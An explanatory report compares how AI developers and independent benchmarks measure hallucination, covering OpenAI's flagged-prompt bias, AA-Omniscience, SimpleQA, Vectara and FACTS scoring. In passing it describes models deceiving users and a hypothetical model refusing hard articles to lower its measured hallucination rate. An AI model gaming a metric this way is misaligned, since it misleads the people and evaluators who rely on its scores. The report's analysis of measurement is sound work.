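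OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) states that Astra makes substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on flagged conversations, but it gives the rates only in a chart. It adds that the improvement is especially large at very low reasoning settings. A customer who runs Astra at high effort should therefore expect a smaller gain over Sol than one who runs it at very low effort.

The error reductions OpenAI reports for successive models can't be reliably combined into one figure. On high-stakes prompts, GPT-5.3 Instant made 26.8% fewer errors with the web than its predecessor, GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer than GPT-5.3 Instant, and the August Sol made about 60% fewer than GPT-5.5 Instant. Multiplying what remains at each step gives 0.732 × 0.475 × 0.40 = 0.14, or 86% fewer errors in about five months. This calculation is valid only if each test used the same prompts, grader,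 unit and web access, and if each model stayed the same between its own launch and its use as a baseline. OpenAI's documents don't establish any of these conditions. For disallowed content, OpenAI warns that policies, graders and datasets change over time and that scores from different cards are generally not comparable, and the same caution applies to factual errors.

### How flagged prompts can favor the new model

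A flagged-prompt set is built from prompts that an earlier model answered incorrectly, which can make a new model look better than it is. Suppose an old and a new model answer the same 10,000 prompts and each makes 1,000 errors, only some of them on the same prompts. The two models are equally accurate, but the new one will look better on a set built from the old one's errors.

| Prompts | Number | Old model's chance of error | New model's chance of error |
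|---|---|---|---|
| Hard for both | 500 | 100% | 100% |
| Hard for the old model only | 1,000 | 50% | 0% |
| Hard for the new model only | 1,000 | 0% | 50% |
| Easy for both | 7,500 | 0% | 0% |

Suppose users flag all 1,000 of the old model's errors, and the developer gives those prompts to the new model. The new model fails on the 500 prompts that are hard for both models and succeeds on the rest. If the developer compares this result with the old model's original answers, all of which were wrong, the new model appears to make 50% fewer errors.

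The old model failed on half of those prompts only by bad luck, since it had an even chance of getting each one right. If the developer reruns it, it will fail on the 500 hard prompts and about 250 of the others, or about 750 in total. The new model's 500 errors are still 33% fewer. Rerunning removes the effect of bad luck, but the set still contains the old model's particular weaknesses and none of the new model's. If users had flagged the new model's errors instead, the old model would have made 33% fewer.

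OpenAI almost certainly does rerun its older models. As noted earlier, its comparison values come from the latest versions of those models, which would make no sense if it were reusing stored answers. The health tests provide more direct evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), published in March, reports that GPT-5.3 Instant scored 54.1% on HealthBench with answers averaging 2,140 characters. In May, when OpenAI used the model as the baseline for GPT-5.5 Instant, it scored 47.9 before any adjustment for length, with answers averaging 1,724 characters. OpenAI had updated its implementation of the benchmark, which could explain the lower score, but regrading the old answers would not have shortened them, so OpenAI must have generated new ones.

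How much bias remains depends on which model's users did the flagging. The cards mention users of "prior models" without naming the models. If these people used the comparison model, the problem in the example applies in full. If they used a much older model whose weaknesses resemble those of the comparison model and the new model equally, neither has an advantage. OpenAI's successive models probably share some weaknesses, so the actual bias may lie between these two cases.

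Training could add to the bias. A developer that trains a new model on the flagged conversations, or on corrections to them, may fix those errors without making the model more accurate elsewhere. OpenAI does not say in its descriptions of the flagged set whether it keeps these conversations out of training, although it has disclosed this kind of information for other tests. The GPT-5.4 card states that two tests of resistance to malicious instructions used portions of the training data and so don't show how the model handles new attacks. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took half the prompts in one set of security tests from an attacking model that it had not used to generate training data. A similar disclosure about the flagged conversations would make the factuality results much easier to interpret.

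The published results give some reason to think that selection is not the main source of the gains. If it were, the flagged set should usually show the largest improvement. For GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant, the improvement was smaller on flagged conversations than on high-stakes prompts. For the August version of Sol, it was about the same on all three sets, and Luna improved about as much on flagged conversations as on factuality-heavy ones. This evidence is weak because the sets differ in difficulty and subject. OpenAI also describes the high-stakes prompts as difficult, and if it judged difficulty by the failures of earlier models, the same bias could affect that set.

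There is a good case for using flagged prompts despite these problems. OpenAI describes its difficult sets as a "sensitive research signal", and the sample sizes in the previous section support this, since the same relative improvement takes far fewer responses to detect when errors are common. Flagged conversations also contain questions that people actually asked and errors that bothered them enough to report, both of which an invented test might miss. However, they leave out errors that nobody noticed, which may be more dangerous for a patient or client who trusts the answer.

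A developer could correct much of the bias by collecting flags from both models' users. In the example, each model would make 750 errors on prompts flagged by its own users and 500 on prompts flagged by the other model's users. Each total would be 1,250, correctly showing that the models are equally accurate. People would have to use the new model before the developer could calculate this result, but a limited trial before launch could supply the flags.

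In the July card, OpenAI also began to publish how often a model repeats the specific error that the user reported in a flagged conversation. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated these errors significantly less often than GPT-5.5, but made only slightly fewer errors overall. Many of its responses must therefore have avoided the reported error but contained another one. The new measure helps a developer check whether it has fixed a known problem, but is a poor guide to general accuracy.

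### Estimating errors in ordinary use

The flagged-prompt results don't show how often a ChatGPT user will encounter an error, and the Astra card warns that error rates on flagged conversations should be much higher than in normal use. But OpenAI already estimates, before release, how often other kinds of bad behavior will occur in normal use, using a method it calls deployment simulation.

According to the July card, OpenAI takes a uniform sample of recent text conversations from users who allow their data to be used for improving models. It removes the old model's last reply from each conversation and has the new model write another. An automated judge labels the new replies. From the results, OpenAI predicted that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies by GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its harassment policy.

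OpenAI can test the method on a model already in use by comparing the simulated rates with the real ones. For GPT-5.5, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for estimates of disallowed content and 1.5 for estimates of misaligned behavior, such as deceiving the user. An estimate within a factor of 1.5 is too rough to confirm a 20% improvement between two models. A hospital could still use it to learn whether to expect errors in one answer in ten or one in a thousand, which it can't learn from any of the percentage reductions.

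The simulations cover "fabricated facts," a category close to hallucination that OpenAI groups with deceptive behavior. They suggested that GPT-5.5 fabricated facts more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI published this result but suspected that removing identifying details had caused false positives, presumably because a reply can look invented when the judge can't see what it refers to. In July, OpenAI described the overall rate as very low and acknowledged that its judge was less precise for this category. These results are therefore too uncertain to support or contradict the improvements on flagged conversations.

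Applying the simulation to ordinary factual errors would take more work, because the judge would have to check each claim on the web instead of labelling a reply. Many conversations, such as requests for stories or computer code, also contain few facts to check, and including them would make the response-level error rate look low. The factuality-heavy set leaves such conversations out. Of the three sets, its results come closest to an everyday error rate for people who ask ChatGPT factual questions, though OpenAI cautions against reading any of the sets that way. Collecting enough responses is unlikely to be an obstacle. By the formula in the previous section, detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take about 10,800 responses per model, a small number for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

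### What other developers count

Anthropic's system cards divide answers to short factual questions into correct, wrong and declined. With all three counts, readers can calculate accuracy, the share of wrong answers, or a score with whatever penalty for wrong answers suits their work. They can also see whether a model reduced its errors by answering more questions correctly or by declining more often, which a percentage reduction in false claims does not show. However, short questions with fixed answers reveal little about long replies, where a model may get the main point right but invent a detail.

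Anthropic also tests for problems that OpenAI's count of factual errors may miss. One is what Anthropic calls input hallucinations, in which the model misrepresents what it has been given. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes two sets of 500 prompts. One set asks for work that needs tools the model doesn't have, such as running code or querying a database, and the other refers to missing attachments. If a model invents the contents of a missing contract, a web search might not expose any falsehood, but a lawyer would consider the invention a serious failure.

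Anthropic also uses the MASK benchmark, which pressures a model to assert something it believes to be false. Mythos Preview was honest in 95.4% of cases, compared with 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These figures are not factual accuracy rates, because a model that has learned something false and repeats it would pass MASK but be marked wrong on a factuality test.

xAI has used two kinds of prompts for its Grok models: information-seeking queries from users, and questions about people's biographies. The user queries resemble OpenAI's tests on ChatGPT traffic and have the same weakness, since outsiders cannot obtain the prompts and repeat the test. Biographies are easier to check because they consist largely of separate facts, such as where someone was born or studied. Outsiders can run a public set of biography questions themselves. A good result on biographies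 may not carry over to tax law or drug interactions, however, and the difficulty depends heavily on how well known the people are.

Google has used an internal count of unsupported claims. A claim can be true but lack support in the material the grader consults. A strict grader would count such a claim as an error, while a lenient one would accept it if it seemed plausible. To compare Google's result with OpenAI's share of factual errors, a reader would need to know what counted as support and how each grader treated claims it could not verify.

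Because of these differences, a reader cannot rank the four companies by their own figures. A lower percentage from xAI than from OpenAI could reflect easier prompts, and a lower one from Google could reflect a different definition. Each company's figures are more useful for comparing its own models if the test has stayed the same.

### Which results developers publish

Developers choose which tests to report as well as how to run them. For example, Mashable reported in May 2026 that Google had declined to provide a hallucination figure for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google may have had no result it considered reliable, so the refusal doesn't show that the model did badly. But companies have more reason to announce an improvement than a decline, so a reader who sees only the figures they volunteer will probably get too favorable a picture.

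Some results appear in an announcement but not in the system card. The GPT-5.3 Instant launch post gives four reductions in hallucination, but the model's card, published a day earlier, has no section on hallucinations. The card does include health results that the launch post omits. They are slightly worse than those of GPT-5.2 Instant, with HealthBench falling from 55.4% to 54.1%. The new model could still hallucinate less on medical, legal and financial prompts, because HealthBench also gives credit for other things, such as asking for missing information. OpenAI found that the model expressed uncertainty more appropriately but was less accurate when local health conditions might matter.

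News reports can further narrow the results readers see. VentureBeat reported that GPT-5.3 Instant reduced hallucinations "by up to 26.8%" and gave three of OpenAI's four figures. It left out the smallest, a 9.6% reduction on flagged conversations without web access. OpenAI had disclosed that figure, but many readers would not have seen it.

The blogger Zvi, reviewing the July card in *GPT-5.6*, writes that OpenAI's cards lack many things that Anthropic's contain. This is one reader's judgement of the cards as a whole. On factuality, a fair comparison would have to credit OpenAI for testing long answers to real users' questions, which Anthropic's three counts do not cover.

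Developers sometimes publish results that make a new model look worse. In 2025, OpenAI reported that its reasoning model o3 hallucinated on 33% of questions in PersonQA, its internal test of facts about public figures. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI report claims its latest models hallucinate more* notes that this was twice the rate of the older o1, and that the smaller o4-mini reached 48%. OpenAI said more research was needed to understand the cause.

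The same report found o3 to be the most accurate of the three models. o3 made more claims overall, and therefore more correct and more incorrect ones. For example, a model might answer 60 of 100 questions, with 45 right and 15 wrong, while its successor answers 90, with 60 right and 30 wrong. The successor is more accurate but hallucinates twice as often. A company that wanted to hide the problem could have published only the accuracy figure.

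OpenAI disclosed a smaller setback when it updated GPT-5 later that year. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that accuracy on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, fell from 46% for the August version to 44% for the October version, while the hallucination rate rose from 49% to 52%. If both rates are shares of all questions, the model declined to answer only 5% of them in August and 4% in October, so it nearly always guessed when it didn't know. If OpenAI ran all 4,326 questions on each version independently, the margin of error for the difference would be about 2 percentage points. The rise in hallucinations is a little larger than that, but the fall in accuracy could be due to chance.

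OpenAI has also corrected published results. On September 22, 2026, nearly three weeks after releasing the GPT-6 Astra card, it replaced the model's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the test, and it recorded the change in the card's log. OpenAI could find that mistake because it had the test settings and the model's answers. An outsider who suspected a similar mistake in the flagged-conversation results would not have the settings or answers needed to check.

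## Independent tests of what models know without search

An outside tester that writes its own questions and runs every model on them doesn't need a developer's unpublished prompts and answers. Artificial Analysis does this with AA-Omniscience, the closed-book test on which GPT-5.5 had an 86% hallucination rate.

### How Artificial Analysis built AA-Omniscience

The first version, released in November 2025, had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues chose fields that are economically important (together they account for 44% of US wages), already use language models heavily and depend on precise facts. They took the facts from official documentation and other well-recognized publications. Fewer than 2% of the questions rely on information first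 published in 2025, so a model with older training data is at little disadvantage.

An automated agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from these sources, then revised or removed the weak ones. One draft asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Many cases do, so the agent narrowed the question to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It removed a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because the date is a detail of the source and not knowledge of Python.

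Artificial Analysis also tried each question on models from many developers and used the results to keep the test difficult. This selection doesn't single out one company's weaknesses the way a flagged-prompt set can. A more specific concern, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge, is that GPT-5's wording of the questions may suit OpenAI's models. At launch, GPT-5 tied with xAI's Grok 4 for the highest accuracy. Measuring any advantage would require a matching set of questions written by another developer's model.

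The prompt includes the topic and instructions to answer without an explanation and to be clear if the model doesn't know or needs more context. The grading rules are strict about details. For example, "1.5" is incorrect when the answer is version 1.5.0 of the NumPy software library.

Two of the grader's examples are hard to reconcile. An answer of 100.2 million counts as correct when the reference answer is 100 million, but 28.1 million is only partially correct when the reference is 28 million. Such inconsistent grading could slightly lower the measured accuracy of models that give extra digits.

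### The launch results

Only three of the 36 models had a positive net score at launch: Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. The table shows how differently models reached scores near or below zero. Only the 4.8 is a published net score; the other net scores and the wrong-answer shares are calculated from the published accuracy and hallucination rates.

| Model, November 2025 | Accuracy | Omniscience hallucination rate | Wrong-answer share | Net score |
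|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 48% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | Just above 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | About −10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 26% | 22% | About −6 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest hallucination rate of any model, but it still gave more wrong answers than correct ones because its knowledge was so limited. GPT-5 had as much knowledge as Grok 4 but guessed more often when it lacked the answer.

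Accuracy rose with model size, but the hallucination rate did not consistently fall. Jackson and colleagues could check this only for open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters and therefore the size. Artificial Analysis's launch announcement cites Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which had a better net score than larger versions of Kimi K2 because its hallucination rate was only 51%. A plausible explanation is that a larger model can store more facts, while how often it says "I don't know" depends more on how the developer trained it. A company that moves to a larger model can therefore expect more correct answers, but the model may still guess as often when it lacks the answer.

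No model led in every field. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in law, software engineering, and humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 did best in business, and Grok 4 did best in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. A hospital and a law firm could reasonably have chosen different models based on the same test.

### Results in November 2026

The best net score has risen quickly, from 4.8 at launch to 40 in June 2026, when Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 had beaten the previous leader by seven points. By the start of November, Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 54 on the revised version, v1.1. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, but the revision is unlikely to explain the rise, because models scored an average of two points lower on v1.1 than on the original (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

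Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 third with 46. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, v1.1 has 3,000 questions. If the models' results were unrelated, the difference between two scores would have a margin of error of roughly four points. Carbon's lead is larger than that margin, but the two-point difference between the Claude models is not.

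Google and Anthropic reached these scores in different ways. On Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, Claude models had the highest accuracy, with Opus 5.5 at 66% on its "Xhigh" setting, just behind Fable 5.1. Google's models had the lowest hallucination rates. Carbon's was 11%, higher than Argon's but lower than the 14% for Cohere's Command A+. Carbon's net score and hallucination rate imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly. It led because it made few errors, even though Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly.

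This nearly reverses the launch results from November 2025, when Anthropic's models had the three lowest hallucination rates and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rate about three times that of Claude Haiku 4.5. A buyer who chose a developer for its reputation for caution would have relied on a pattern that lasted less than a year.

OpenAI's newest models have results similar to Anthropic's. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on November 17, gives hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. It ranks Astra second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2, but doesn't state either model's accuracy. If Astra's accuracy were about 67%, about 19% of all its responses would be wrong answers, slightly less than the 22% for Fable 5.1.

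Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Neon scored one point higher than Carbon on the overall Intelligence Index, but it gives no separate AA-Omniscience result for Neon. The index combines nine tests, so a one-point gain doesn't show whether Neon is as cautious as Carbon.

The index can also penalize a model for replacing an abstention with a correct answer. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the total, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up 5%. A correct answer in place of an abstention raises accuracy, but it also raises the hallucination rate by removing a response from that rate's denominator. If Fable 5.1 had correctly answered 30 of the questions on which it abstained, its accuracy would have risen from 68.4% to 69.4% and its hallucination rate from 70.0% to 72.3%. Its index score would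 have been very slightly lower, even though it made no additional errors. The net score doesn't have this problem.

Results for the Fable models may also include answers from another model. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5, Anthropic's safety system passed questions to Claude Opus 4.8 in about 8% of tasks across the index, mostly scientific questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* notes that Artificial Analysis counted these answers in its scores, while another tester, Vals AI, published one set of results that included them and another that treated every refusal as a failure. The combined score is more useful to a customer who will use the model with fallback switched on, but less useful for judging what Fable itself knows.

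### Public and private questions

Artificial Analysis publishes a sample of the questions and keeps the rest private. For v1.1, it compared the net scores of 86 models on the two sets. The correlation was 0.991 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship), and public scores averaged 0.2 points lower. A researcher can therefore get a good estimate of a model's overall result from the public questions alone. Jackson and colleagues warned that the first public set, with 600 questions, was too small to give reliable results for individual fields.

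Some of this agreement is by design. Artificial Analysis says it recalibrated the public set to give results consistent with the private one. If it used the same 86 models for the recalibration, we would expect a high correlation among them. Testing models released later would provide a stronger check.

The comparison also can't show whether models had learned the published answers, because Artificial Analysis released the new public set with v1.1 in October 2026, and models already on the market could not have trained on it. The result does provide a baseline for later models. If one does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, its developer may have trained it on the public ones, or it may have picked them up from the web.

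With 600 public questions, as in the first version, a model like Fable 5.1 would need to score about seven points higher on the public set before chance became an unlikely explanation. A gain that large by one model would barely change the correlation across all models, so each model's difference is a more useful check.

Some kinds of contamination would raise both scores equally. Artificial Analysis sends private questions to developers' servers whenever it tests their models. A developer that kept those questions could find the answers and train on them, although there is no evidence that any has. A developer could also write thousands of similar questions from the same kinds of sources. A model trained on them would learn real facts, but its score might overstate how much it knows about subjects outside the 42 topics.

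### SimpleQA and the problem of ownership

The best-known alternative is SimpleQA, which OpenAI researchers Wei, Karina and colleagues introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). OpenAI's own models are among those tested on it. Human trainers wrote its 4,326 questions, each meant to have a single answer that would not change over time. A second trainer answered each question independently, and the researchers kept only those on which the two agreed. They estimated that about 3% of the remaining questions had problems, such as a wrong or ambiguous answer.

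In *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe further problems with SimpleQA: incorrect answers, an uneven mix of topics, and questions that largely repeated one another. Repetition makes a test less informative than its length suggests, because a model that answers one question correctly will often answer related ones correctly too. The researchers removed duplicates, balanced the topics, checked conflicting sources and revised the grading instructions. The resulting set of 1,000 questions is cleaner but less precise. At 55% accuracy, its margin of error is about 3 percentage points, twice that of the original.

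Both tests use an F-score, which combines accuracy with the share of attempted answers that are correct. If a model attempts *T* of *N* questions and gets *C* right, its score is

F = 2*C* / (*N* + *T*).

One more guess adds 1 to the F-score's denominator and, on average, 2*p* to its numerator, where *p* is the chance that the guess is right. Guessing therefore raises the score whenever *p* is greater than F/2. A model with an F-score of 55.6% can improve it with any guess that has more than a 28% chance of being right, including guesses that are more likely to be wrong than right. Under AA-Omniscience's net score, the threshold is 50%.

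When Haas and colleagues released SimpleQA Verified in September 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 55.6, ahead of GPT-5. In November 2025, Google reported 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 34.9% for GPT-5.1 and 29.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. All of these models have since been replaced, so the scores are a poor guide to which developer leads now.

A Google model coming first on Google's test is not evidence of manipulation, but when AA-Omniscience launched, GPT-5 had higher accuracy on it than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reversal could be due to the tests' different subjects, their different scores, GPT-5's role in writing the questions for one of them, or Google's choices about which SimpleQA questions to keep.

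Owning a test can also put a company at a disadvantage. OpenAI's trainers looked for questions that its own models answered incorrectly, so SimpleQA may be harder for those models than for their rivals. But the owner has a more lasting advantage because it controls the test. It knows the questions first, decides which ones are faulty, and can choose when to publish a comparison.

SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified are both public, which limits how far an owner can abuse its control of the test, but developers can train on the published answers. A claim to have the most factual model is therefore stronger if it holds on tests with different owners, including at least one with private questions.

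### Artificial Analysis's ties to developers

Artificial Analysis doesn't sell a competing model, but it works with all three leading American developers. It had early access to GPT-5.5, and it said in a September 1 post that it had helped Anthropic evaluate Fable 5.1 before release (reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026)). On November 10, it announced a partnership with Google DeepMind to launch a test of how well models work with complex visual files. Eight days later, it used that test in its article on Neon.

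Some results are hard for others to check because the model was tested before its general release. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), Google had released Carbon only to selected users when it ranked first on AA-Omniscience. Most outsiders could not have rerun even the public questions that day.

The published results show little sign of favoritism. Artificial Analysis reported GPT-5.5's high hallucination rate despite OpenAI's early access arrangement, and it placed Claude Fable 5.2 one point ahead of Neon on Google DeepMind's visual test. Working with several competitors also gives it less reason to favor any one of them. It may still have a reason to stay on good terms with developers as a group, and comparing their scores wouldn't show whether it does.

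### Hedged answers, ordinary questions and search

AA-Omniscience has models answer without explanation, which makes grading easier but rules out much of what a careful person would say. For example, a model can't add that a figure is probably right but comes from an older edition of a manual, a warning that could prevent a mistake in a chat. Two models with the same score may therefore differ greatly in how well they warn users about doubtful answers.

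The questions are also much harder than most questions people ask. Artificial Analysis designed them for experts, selected them for difficulty, and removed the ones that models had come to answer easily, so Fable 5.1's 22% wrong-answer share does not mean that it gets the same share of everyday questions wrong. The questions are all in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries such as the United States and Britain, so the results may not apply to someone asking about Brazilian tax law in Portuguese.

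A closed-book score also doesn't show how a model performs with search. A model that knows little but recognizes its limits could do well if it looks up what it doesn't know. Jackson and colleagues suggest models like Claude Haiku 4.5 may suit this kind of work, but they argue that a model needs some knowledge to search well. In an example from Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, a user asks about "MCP" (the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software). A model that doesn't recognize the abbreviation may search for "Multi Client Persistence" and base its answer on the wrong pages.

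## Independent tests with documents, web search and long conversations

Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience at the start of November 2026, but it does less well when it has a text to work from. On a leaderboard that tests summaries of supplied articles, its hallucination rate in late 2026 was 12.1%, higher than that of Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The order is reversed on AA-Omniscience, where Argon's rate was 4.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's was 50% on an earlier version of the test.

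Argon's 12.1% can't be compared directly with the 2.2% of AA-Omniscience questions it answered wrongly, because an AA-Omniscience answer is one fact, while a summary may contain ten or more. If errors were independent, a model that got only 1.3% of claims wrong would still make at least one error in 12% of its ten-claim summaries. Argon's error rate per claim could well be lower when it works from documents than when it answers from memory.

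The reversed ranking is harder to dismiss. A closed-book test rewards a model for recognizing what it doesn't know and declining to answer. That skill helps little when a model summarizes an article, because it already has all the facts it needs and must avoid adding others.

### How Vectara scores summaries

Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents, runs the summary leaderboard. It gives each model more than 7,700 articles to summarize, some as long as 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). About half are easy to follow, such as a news article about panic attacks, and half are complex, such as a technical manual page on how an electronic device starts up. Vectara keeps the articles private. It instructs the model to use only the given passage, not to infer anything, and to keep the summary under 20% of the original length.

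A classifier (a model trained to sort text into categories) then compares each summary with its article. Vectara's classifier, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and any summary below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The published rate is therefore a response-level error rate. A summary that scores 0.49 counts the same as one that scores 0.02, even though 0.49 is much weaker evidence of a hallucination. With this many articles, chance shifts a rate like Argon's by only about 0.7 percentage points in either direction.

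Vectara leaves refusals out of the hallucination rate and reports them separately as an answer rate, so a model can improve its score by refusing the hardest articles. Suppose a model would hallucinate on 100 of 1,000 articles but refuses 50 of those 100. Its hallucination rate falls from 10% to 5.3%, and its answer rate of 95% would still have qualified it for the top-25 chart that Vectara published when it launched the current version. A model could also do well by copying a sentence or two from each article, since the score doesn't measure whether a summary covers the important points. Vectara publishes the average summary length, which helps readers spot this.

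At that launch, in November 2025, the small and inexpensive Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite led with a rate of 3.3%. The much more capable Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6% and missed the top 25. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Vectara describes these as "thinking", or reasoning, models.

One plausible reason for reasoning models' poor results is that they add their own conclusions. If an article gives a company's revenue as $40 million one year and $50 million the next, a reasoning model may write that revenue grew by 25%. That is true, but the article doesn't state it and the prompt forbids inference. A bank that needs an exact record of the document might agree that this is an error, while an analyst would probably find the calculation useful.

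Reasoning models may also have high rates because they write longer summaries, with more chances for a mistake, or because they paraphrase in ways that confuse the classifier. Someone would have to read a sample of the flagged summaries and separate the valid deductions from the inventions and contradictions to tell these explanations apart. Until then, a high rate on this leaderboard shows that a model departs from the text more often than its rivals, but not how often the departures are false.

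Vectara benefits commercially when hallucination looks like a serious problem, because it sells HHEM and another product that corrects hallucinations. Its launch article ends by offering both. Vectara also controls how hard the test is, and rates rose when it replaced its original 1,000 articles with the current set. This is a reason to be careful with the absolute rates, but less of a reason to doubt the ranking, since Vectara has no obvious motive to put one developer's model ahead of another's.

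### The four parts of FACTS

Vectara tests one skill, while Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) combines four tests, covering documents, images, memory and web search. Kaggle, a data-science platform owned by Google, runs the models and holds the private questions. Google has published the other 3,513 questions.

The document test, FACTS Grounding, is the closest to Vectara's. People wrote requests to summarize, answer questions about or rewrite a supplied document, and a response fails if it contains a single unsupported claim. The two tests differ mainly in how they treat evasive answers. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter and is told only that the company "faced challenges". The document supports this answer, but FACTS Grounding counts it as a failure because it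 doesn't address the request. A similarly vague summary would probably pass on Vectara's leaderboard.

FACTS Parametric tests memory with 2,104 trivia questions, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. Cheng and colleagues chose questions that reflect what many users want to know and whose answers appear in Wikipedia, then kept only those that five open-weight models all failed to answer.

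FACTS Search has 1,884 questions that usually require several steps. In one, the model must identify three Olympic boxers and add up their birth years. Every model uses the same search engine, Brave, so the results depend on how well the model searches and reads. A commercial product with a different search engine could do better or worse.

For FACTS Multimodal, people listed the essential facts for each of about 1,500 questions about images. To pass, a response must cover those facts and contradict nothing in the list, the image or common knowledge. In one example, a model correctly identifies a Mexican locomotive but gets the year of its introduction wrong, so the response fails.

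The table shows accuracy in percent for six of the 15 models in the December 2025 results. The 95% margins of error are about 3.5 points for images and between 1.6 and 3.3 points for the other parts.

| Model | Documents | Images | Memory | Search | FACTS Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 46.1 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 46.9 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 44.1 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 61.8 |
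| Grok 4 | 54.7 | 25.7 | 58.6 | 75.3 | 53.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 39.2 | 30.6 | 73.2 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | 41.8 | 43.2 | 62.4 | 49.4 |

In its announcement, Google DeepMind highlighted that Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on search and 35% fewer on memory. It also published the document scores, which fell from 74.2% to 69.0%, but didn't comment on them. That drop means the share of failed responses on the document test rose by a fifth. It is larger than chance would easily explain, and it fits Gemini 3 Pro's poor result on Vectara's leaderboard. A company that upgraded because of the search and memory figures, but used the model mainly to summarize contracts, might have ended up with a worse tool.

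Abstentions also count as errors in the 55% figure. Cheng and colleagues report how often each model declined to answer, so readers can work out the share of wrong answers. On search, that share fell from 23.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 11.8% for Gemini 3 Pro, a 50% reduction. The rest of the improvement came from Gemini 3 Pro declining to answer less often.

Separating wrong answers from abstentions also changes some of the rankings. Claude Opus 4.5 was more than ten points behind Gemini 3 Pro in search accuracy, but it answered only 9.9% of the questions wrongly because it declined 16.9% of them. However, Claude would be the better choice only for a user who considers a wrong answer more than about 5.6 times as bad as a correct answer is good.

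The FACTS Score rewards complete and correct answers, so it does not rank models by how often they hallucinate. On the memory test, GPT-5 mini came second to last, with 16.0% accuracy, but it also answered the smallest share of questions wrongly of all 15 models, about 16%, because it declined two-thirds of them. On images, Gemini 3 Pro was slightly more accurate than GPT-5 because it covered more of the essential facts. GPT-5 was better at avoiding false statements, with contradictions in 35% of its responses compared with 43% for Gemini 3 Pro.

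The overall score is a plain average of the four parts, so it is misleading for a model that lacks a result on one of them. No model reached 47% on images at launch, while the leader scored 84% on search. Without its image score, Grok 4's average would have risen from 53.6 to 62.9, and the model would have moved from fourth place to second. Comparing two models by overall score on the current board is reliable only if both have results for all four parts. Otherwise, it is better to compare them one part at a time.

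### Reading the document scores

The document scores depend heavily on the two models that grade the responses, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Cheng and colleagues compared candidate graders with human ratings of 320 responses. The human raters found about 79% of them fully supported. Readers can work out from the published results how each grader judged the fully supported responses and the rest.

| Grader | Supported responses wrongly rejected | Unsupported responses caught | Overall agreement with people |
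|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27% | 68% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17% | 49% | 76% |

Agreement alone is again a poor way to judge a grader, because one that approved every response would have scored 79%. Cheng and colleagues therefore chose their graders using a measure that gives equal weight to supported and unsupported responses.

The two graders would have given this sample an average score of about 70%, compared with 79% from human raters. The share of Gemini 3 Pro's responses that contained something unsupported could therefore be considerably lower than the 31% implied by its score of 69.0%, particularly since some responses failed for being unhelpful. The comparison between models is more reliable, provided the graders make similar mistakes on each model's responses.

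### Whether Google's board favors Google

That condition is less certain when the same company developed the grader and one of the models being tested, because language models tend to prefer their own output. For this reason, Cheng and colleagues used both Gemini and GPT-5 to grade the document test. The memory and search tests have only Gemini graders, but they also tried a mixed panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 on the memory test, and the models' ranking stayed the same.

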